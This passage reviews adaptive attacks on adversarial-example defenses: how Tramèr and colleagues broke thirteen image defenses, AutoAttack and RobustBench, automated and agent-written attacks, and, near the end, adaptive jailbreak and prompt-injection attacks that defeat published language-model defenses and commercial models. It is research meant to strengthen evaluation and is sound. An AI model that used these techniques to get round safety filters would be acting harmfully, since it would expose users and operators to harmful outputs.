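Both results suggested that the attacks had not finished. The inventors had used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget ε, so an attack that starts at the original image can reach the edge of the budget only if it never changes direction.

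At a budget of 0.01, accuracy was 48% in the original evaluation. Tripling the step size reduced it to 26%. Using 50 steps reduced it to 20% and 250 steps to 10%, but more steps made no further difference. Running the attack three times on each image reduced accuracy to 7%.

The remaining images seemed hard for PGD, so the team switched to an attack that Brendel had developed with others. Like the Boundary Attack, it starts from a heavily altered image that the model already gets wrong and moves toward the original. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack a few times lowered it to 0%. Most of the drop came from changing the settings of an attack that the defense's inventors had already used.

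### k-Winners-Take-All: hidden gradients

k-Winners-Take-All keeps the k largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. The version with the best reported results keeps one output in ten. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, making the model's scores jump. The inventors intended this, because it makes the gradient useless to an attacker.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the loss near a normal image. Within changes of 0.1% to the image, the loss stayed almost flat, jumped to a new level, and stayed flat again. The gradient gives only the slope of one flat stretch, so it can't be used to predict the next jump.

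They estimated the broader slope by averaging over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at every step. This resembles EOT, except that the attacker adds the randomness. After 100 steps, the defense's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16% with adversarial training and from 13.1% to 0% without it. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, averaging over 2,000 copies was enough to reduce accuracy to 9% on 100 images.

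The same type of network keeps over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding k-Winners-Take-All removed nearly all the robustness that the training would have given. PGD probably could not find good adversarial examples during training either, so the network never learned to resist them.

The inventors had also tried transfer attacks, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. Even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% accuracy. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that Tramèr's team suspected a query-based attack would work but didn't test one. Croce and Hein tested one that makes random changes and keeps those that help, and it reduced accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images.

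### The Odds are Odd: imitating a normal image

The Odds are Odd is a detector. It adds random noise to an image many times and measures how the model's scores change. For each class other than the predicted one, it computes

lead on the image − average lead on noisy copies,

where the lead is the predicted class's score minus the other class's score. If the result is too high for any class, the detector rejects the image.

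Suppose a model calls a normal image a truck, with a lead of 6 over "frog", and noise reduces the lead to 5, a drop of 1. PGD pushes the model towards extreme confidence, so its adversarial examples might have a lead of 30 that noise cuts to 12, a drop of 18. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change stop just past the decision boundary, so their lead might be only 0.1. Noise might then return the model to the right class with a lead of 4, which makes the drop 0.1 − (−4) = 4.1. A threshold of 3 on the drop would catch both attacks and accept the normal image.

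The defense's designers had tried an adaptive attack that combined PGD with EOT. It made the adversarial examples more resistant to noise but left the model far too confident in them. A successful attack has to make both the confidence and the resistance to noise look normal.

Tramèr and colleagues did this by copying a normal image. To disguise a truck as a frog, they took the model's scores z for a real frog picture and changed the truck picture x′ to minimize

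sum over classes j of [ zⱼ(x′) − zⱼ(frog) ]².

This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the adversarial images. A much slower version of the detector, which uses ten kinds of noise, caught 10%. When the team also averaged this loss over random noise, detection fell to 0%, which made the detector more likely to reject a normal image than an adversarial one.

They expect copying scores to work less well if the underlying classifier were adversarially trained, because it is hard to make such models give one image the scores of another. They did not test that combination.

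### Asymmetrical Adversarial Training: a flawed loss

Asymmetrical Adversarial Training was the defense Tramèr and colleagues expected to withstand their attacks. It trains one detector per class to accept images of that class and reject adversarially altered images of other classes. In one version, an ordinary classifier chooses a label, and the detector for that label must accept the image. The other version chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low. The defense's inventors had tested the detectors separately and designed an adaptive attack on the whole system.

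The fault was in the attack loss. Against the version with a separate classifier, the attack fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes. If the classifier labeled the image "frog", the attack might use its limited budget to raise the ship detector's score, which the defense would never check.

Against the version without a separate classifier, the attack's loss was the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the truck detector gives a picture of a truck a score of 5 and the frog detector gives it 3. If a change to the picture raises both scores by 4, the loss rises from 3 to 7, but the answer is still "truck". Because the loss is inconsistent in this way, a better optimizer would not have fixed the attack.

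The new attack picks one wrong class and pushes the model towards it. Once the model predicts that class by a small margin, the attack raises only that class's detector score. It tries all nine wrong classes, with 100 PGD steps for each, and keeps the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of normal images, accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for the version with a separate classifier and from 55% to 37% for the other. The 37% is below what ordinary adversarial training achieves.

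These are only upper bounds, but the team gave reasons to think they are close to the true values. The defense is simple and shows no sign of gradient masking. When changes to the image are unlimited, raising a detector's score produces recognizable pictures of its class, as happens with other robust models. The attack is also simple, which leaves less room for mistakes. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only one point.

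### A misread warning sign

Verma and Swami, in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (2019), borrowed an idea from the transmission of noisy signals. They gave each class a string of bits, trained several networks to predict different bits, and chose the class whose string best matched the output. An attacker would have to change many bits to turn one class's string into another's.

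Verma and Swami plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget. On handwritten digits, their defense still had nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey and should leave accuracy at about 10%. They mentioned the grey image to explain why accuracy drops around 0.5, but did not check whether the accuracy there was too high. They cited the 2019 guide and called the curve "crucial evidence" that they were not relying on gradient masking, because accuracy eventually falls to near zero.

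Tramèr and colleagues took the 40% as a clear sign of gradient masking and found the cause in the code, which squashed each network's output into a fixed range and then took logarithms twice. This made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the unnecessary steps and using a more stable loss reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to under 20%. The team then targeted each wrong class, restarted each attack five times, and counted an attack as successful if any intermediate image worked, even if the final one failed. These changes brought accuracy to under 5%, compared with the 57% in the original paper.

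### Partial value in the broken defenses

Tramèr and colleagues allow that the ideas behind these defenses may have some value, and ME-Net is the best example. It deletes random pixels from images, tries to rebuild them, and trains a network on the results. When the team removed the rebuilding step and attacked only the network, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. Although 10% is low, it is surprising for a network that had never trained on adversarial examples, since ordinary networks usually fall to 0%.

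ME-Net's inventors also combined it with adversarial training, but their attack did not average over the random deletions. Averaging 40 gradients at each step reduced accuracy from 50% to 32%, which is worse than the over 40% that the same type of network reaches with adversarial training alone. Croce and Hein measured only 26.3% for an adversarially trained ME-Net, so 32% was probably still too high.

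Mixup Inference seems to have added almost no robustness. The new attack left 43.9% accuracy, and the same network without the defense scored 42.5%. The team stopped there because further attacks would have taken too much computing time. Zimmermann and colleagues later found that this attack fails their test with planted adversarial examples, so the defense's true accuracy under attack may well be lower.

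### Responses from inventors and reviewers

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors of all thirteen defenses before publication and offered to share the adversarial examples. The inventors of twelve replied, and all confirmed that the new evaluations were accurate.

The NeurIPS reviewers were divided at first. One objected that the technical part of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues was not new, because the attacks used known techniques, mainly BPDA, EOT and better settings for PGD. Tramèr and colleagues agree that the techniques were known, but argue that if well-known tools can break all thirteen defenses, the fault lies in how researchers use them. The Ensemble Diversity defense supports this, since better settings for PGD alone reduced its accuracy from 48% to 7%. If the attacks had been of a new kind, it would have been unclear whether the defenses' inventors could have found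 the weaknesses themselves.

Another reviewer, a self-described security expert, wanted a more exact description of what the attacker can access. Calling an attack white-box doesn't specify whether the attacker can see the training data, the gradients, the scores or only the labels. The reviewer cited *Beware the Black-Box* to argue that some black-box attackers are in certain ways more powerful than an attacker who can only compute gradients.

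This affects the paper's practical use more than its main finding. The inventors of all thirteen defenses claimed resistance to white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, scores and labels at will. The attacks therefore refute those claims, but they don't show how little access would have been enough, which someone running a system with secret weights would need to know. The reviewer still considered the paper important, and after several rounds of discussion the conference accepted it as valuable "although being not perfect".

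## Effects on research practice and the dispute over automation

### How far the guides changed testing

Tramèr and colleagues partly credit "community efforts and guidelines" for the rise in adaptive testing, from almost none of the new defenses in 2017 to nearly all in 2020. These figures rest on small samples. For 2017 and 2018, they cite Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detection methods and Athalye and colleagues' study of nine defenses. The 2020 figure matches what they found in the thirteen defenses they examined.

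The dates limit how much of the rise the guides can explain. The share of defenses tested this way had reached a third before the 2019 guide came out, and the 2020 guide can't have caused the later rise to nearly all, because it reported that rise. The 2019 guide may have helped between 2018 and 2020, but so may Carlini's 2018 web page and the public failure of the ICLR 2018 defenses. Croce and Hein called the 2019 guide "seminal" but found that papers whose authors tried to follow it could still overestimate robustness.

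Outside observers agree that practice changed, but they offer impressions rather than counts. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) says researchers were quickly adopting adaptive tests. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) says the high bar set by the 2020 guide has greatly reduced the number of poor defenses that gain attention.

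Researchers still treat the 2020 guide as a standard, now mostly for language models. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) call adaptive evaluation "a prerequisite" for credible safety claims and cite the guide for the method. They studied a defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it should refuse. The defense's inventors had tested it against a modified attack and reported a 0% success rate. Derya and Sunar's attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average, so the original adaptive test had been too weak, like the tests of the thirteen defenses in 2020. They then proposed a replacement defense and attacked it with full knowledge of how it works, succeeding 7% of the time with their best attack.

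*APEX* (2026), a paper on protecting AI agents that use software tools, also includes adaptive tests. Its authors tried one further attack on one model but left it out of their reported results because it did little better than the standard attacks and so barely tested the defense. They were right not to count a weak attack as evidence of robustness. But that setting still lacks a strong test, which they acknowledge would need different attacks.

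### AutoAttack and the reviewers' question

The 2020 guide's most disputed claim is that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Tramèr and colleagues support it with the informal rule that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. They conclude that people must design attacks by hand for each defense, and that no automated tool can ever evaluate every defense thoroughly.

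Two NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues asked about AutoAttack, a tool that Croce and Hein had just released. One asked whether the failures described in the paper could be turned into automated attacks. The other agreed with the paper's claim in general but pointed out that better settings for PGD had been enough to break many of the defenses, and that a tool might be able to find such settings. This reviewer asked how many of the thirteen defenses really needed a hand-designed attack.

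AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous ones. Nobody has to tune it for a new defense. The first two attacks are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically. They start with steps of twice the perturbation budget and check their progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the attack loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, they halve the step size and continue from the best image so far. The third attack searches for the smallest change that fools the model. The fourth is a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps the useful ones.

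One of the PGD versions uses cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, which for a correctly classified image is

loss = −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the model's three highest scores. If a truck image scores 10 for "truck", 7 for "frog" and 4 for "ship", the loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5, so a model can't make the gradient vanish just by producing very large scores. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets one wrong class at a time.

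Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. They offered it as a minimal test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack.

After the rebuttal, the first reviewer wrote that adaptive attacks beat AutoAttack "in many cases". The published comparison covers only the four of the thirteen defenses that Croce and Hein had also tested. On two of them, AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while the hand-designed attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defenses that detect and reject adversarial examples. But hand-designed attacks don't always do better, since Croce and Hein measured a lower accuracy for ME-Net using AutoAttack.

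### RobustBench: a standard test with exclusions

AutoAttack made it possible to rank defenses on equal terms. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that Bunzel calls the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness. The organizers run AutoAttack on each model themselves and invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. If anyone finds a stronger attack, the site lists the lower accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure. The software also displays a warning when its result may be unreliable.

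To keep the ranking reliable, Croce and colleagues exclude defenses whose gradients are generally zero, defenses that make random choices (such as ME-Net and Mixup Inference), and defenses that solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image. They largely concede Tramèr and colleagues' point when they write that no standard test works well across such defenses, so researchers have to tailor an attack to each one.

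For the remaining models, the fixed test is hard to improve on. In 2021, the leading CIFAR-10 model had 66.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the best known combination of attacks. That model used adversarial training, which adds no new mechanism for an attacker to work around.

### A defense that misleads AutoAttack

A recent group of defenses shows how a fixed set of attacks can fail even when the gradients are usable. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, studied networks that have a second, "dummy" output for every class, so a network for ten classes has twenty outputs. During training, the network learns to send adversarial images of trucks, for example, to "dummy truck". In use, the defense counts "dummy truck" as "truck", so the final answer is still correct.

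Suppose an image of a truck scores 8 for "truck", 5 for "dummy truck" and 3 for "frog". An attack that lowers "truck" to 4 and raises "dummy truck" to 7 meets AutoAttack's objective, because "dummy truck" now scores higher than "truck". But the defense still classifies the image as a truck, since it counts "dummy truck" as "truck". To succeed, an attacker has to make another real class, or its dummy, score higher than both truck outputs.

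Yu and colleagues changed the attack loss to push down the outputs for both the correct class and its dummy class, with more weight on whichever is higher. On CIFAR-10 at the standard perturbation budget, the best-known dummy-class defense had 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its accuracy was 32.01% after 100 steps of the new attack, and 29.52% under a longer version that also targeted particular wrong classes. The accuracy of two other dummy-class defenses fell from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%.

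The new attack outperformed AutoAttack after three steps, although AutoAttack takes about 4,900. Studying how the defense works was therefore more useful than adding computing power would have been. The example closely fits the informal rule of Tramèr and colleagues and also illustrates the inconsistent attack losses they warned about.

### Searching for an attack automatically

An automated tool can adapt its attacks to each defense. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, noticed that experts often reuse the same techniques, and built a program that searches through combinations of them. It can choose the attack algorithm and its settings, change the attack loss, remove a layer of the network, or apply BPDA to a step without a usable gradient.

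The program first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack. It then tries 64 attacks on a small sample of images, keeps the best quarter, and repeats this with more images until one attack remains. It runs the search again on the images on which that attack failed, usually until it has a sequence of three attacks. It always checks the resulting adversarial examples against the original defense.

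Yao and colleagues compared the program with AutoAttack on 24 defended models. On ten of them, the program lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On five leading adversarially trained models, the two tools differed by less than 0.1 points, so the program's advantage was almost entirely on defenses with unusual mechanisms.

The largest gain was on a detector. AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy to 77.64%, while a sequence of eight attacks found by the program reduced it to 26.87%. That was lower than the 31.6% the detector's inventors had reached with their own adaptive attacks.

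Yao and colleagues' program did slightly worse than Tramèr and colleagues' hand-designed attacks on two of the thirteen defenses from 2020. For k-Winners-Take-All, Yao and colleagues deliberately removed the technique known to work, and the program found another attack that left 2.31% accuracy, compared with 0.16% for the hand-designed attack and 5.40% for AutoAttack. For Turning a Weakness into a Strength, the program left 3.07% accuracy, compared with 0% for the hand-designed attack.

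On another k-Winners-Take-All model, the result depended heavily on computing time. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the model's accuracy was 64.91% under AutoAttack and 63.56% under the search with its normal time limit. Accuracy under the search fell to 17.70% when each attack was allowed 30 seconds per image, so the first search had overstated the model's robustness by more than a factor of three.

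Yao and colleagues say that they automated only part of the work. Their program combines techniques that people have already added to it. In 2021, the researchers thought that fully automated methods could not invent new kinds of attack.

### AI agents as attackers

Language models can read a defense's code and write an attack for it, so they aren't limited to a fixed list of techniques. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 75 implementations of image defenses to measure how well models do this. Carlini and Tramèr, who both worked on it, had coauthored a 2020 paper stating that adaptive attacks could not be automated.

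Of the 75 implementations, 51 come from real research code. The team began with more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them to 211 that proposed clearly different defenses and came with code. They could run the defenses from only 46 of those papers, mostly because of outdated software libraries and missing instructions. Few researchers seem to have released the one-line command that the 2019 guide asks for, although some of these papers may predate it. The other 24 implementations come from a Google course on evaluating robustness, whose creators had rewritten published defenses to make them easy to analyze.

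The agent receives the defense's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the perturbation budget. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy on them falls below half of its clean accuracy. Even a perfect attacker might not score 100%, because some defenses work. Madry's adversarially trained network from the 2017 challenge, for example, kept just over half of its clean accuracy under the attacks of 2018.

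General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. The team did better with an agent that works through four sub-tasks. They modelled these on how human experts attack a defense, citing the 2019 guide. The agent must run the defense correctly on an image, obtain usable gradients, carry out a single-step FGSM attack, and extend it to many steps. The best model in the March 2025 version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed these sub-tasks for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 research defenses, respectively. The reported success rate of 21% is based on the fourth sub-task.

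In half of the 40 failures, the agent never got as far as attacking because it couldn't get the defense to run in the required form. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the TensorFlow library. The score therefore depends heavily on software skills. But the agent also lacked the skill that the two guides are meant to teach. When an FGSM attack worked and the longer attack failed because of masked gradients, the agent never found the right fix. Giving models an earlier paper that had already broken the defense didn't help much.

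Results improved within a few months. The table combines the March figures with those that *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported at ICML that July.

| Attacker | Research defenses broken | Course exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

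These results are more than a year old, and newer models are much better at long programming tasks, so the results are best read as a lower limit on what agents can do in late 2026. In related work on language models, *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that devised attack algorithms better than more than 30 existing ones, mostly by recombining them. *Claudini* calls for such searches to be the minimum test for new defenses.

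The 2020 claim was right about tools that treat every defense alike, as the dummy classes show, but it went too far in ruling out automation altogether. The informal rule covers attacks chosen before seeing the defense, whereas an agent can read the code first and then choose an attack, as a person does. Such an agent will miss some weaknesses, but so do human experts, including the inventors of all thirteen defenses in the 2020 paper. Only experiments can show how often agents miss them, since the rate can't be inferred from the informal rule.

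### The lesson in language models

Researchers who moved from images to language models often went back to weaker tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that the field had overlooked the need for strong adaptive attacks. Many teams tested their defenses on fixed lists of old attack prompts, while others ran general-purpose attacks with little computing power and didn't adapt them to the defense. The group, which includes Tramèr, considers this worse than the state of adversarial machine learning a decade earlier.

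Researchers examined twelve recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material a model reads, such as a web page). For each defense, they chose the kind of attack that seemed most likely to work and adapted it. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defenses. Over 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of the defenses, although the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

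The twelve defenses, like the thirteen from 2020, were not a random sample, but the result shows that the original tests had missed serious weaknesses. Automating attacks is also harder with language models than with image classifiers. A person who attacks an image classifier usually writes a program that finds adversarial examples with little computation. Programs that search for harmful prompts are slower and less reliable, and skilled people still often beat them.

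Tests of complete commercial systems had more mixed results. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it had run the same attacks against four leading models. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as reusable attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. It found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each.

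The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power and adapted each attack to a single published defense, whereas FAR.AI tested whole products with several layers of protection and estimated what a low-effort attacker would have to spend. FAR.AI used the same attacks on every model, which makes the comparison fair, as it does on RobustBench, but means that nobody tailored the attacks to the two strongest models. FAR.AI withheld some attacks and warns that its result doesn't certify either model as secure. It also says that an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models.
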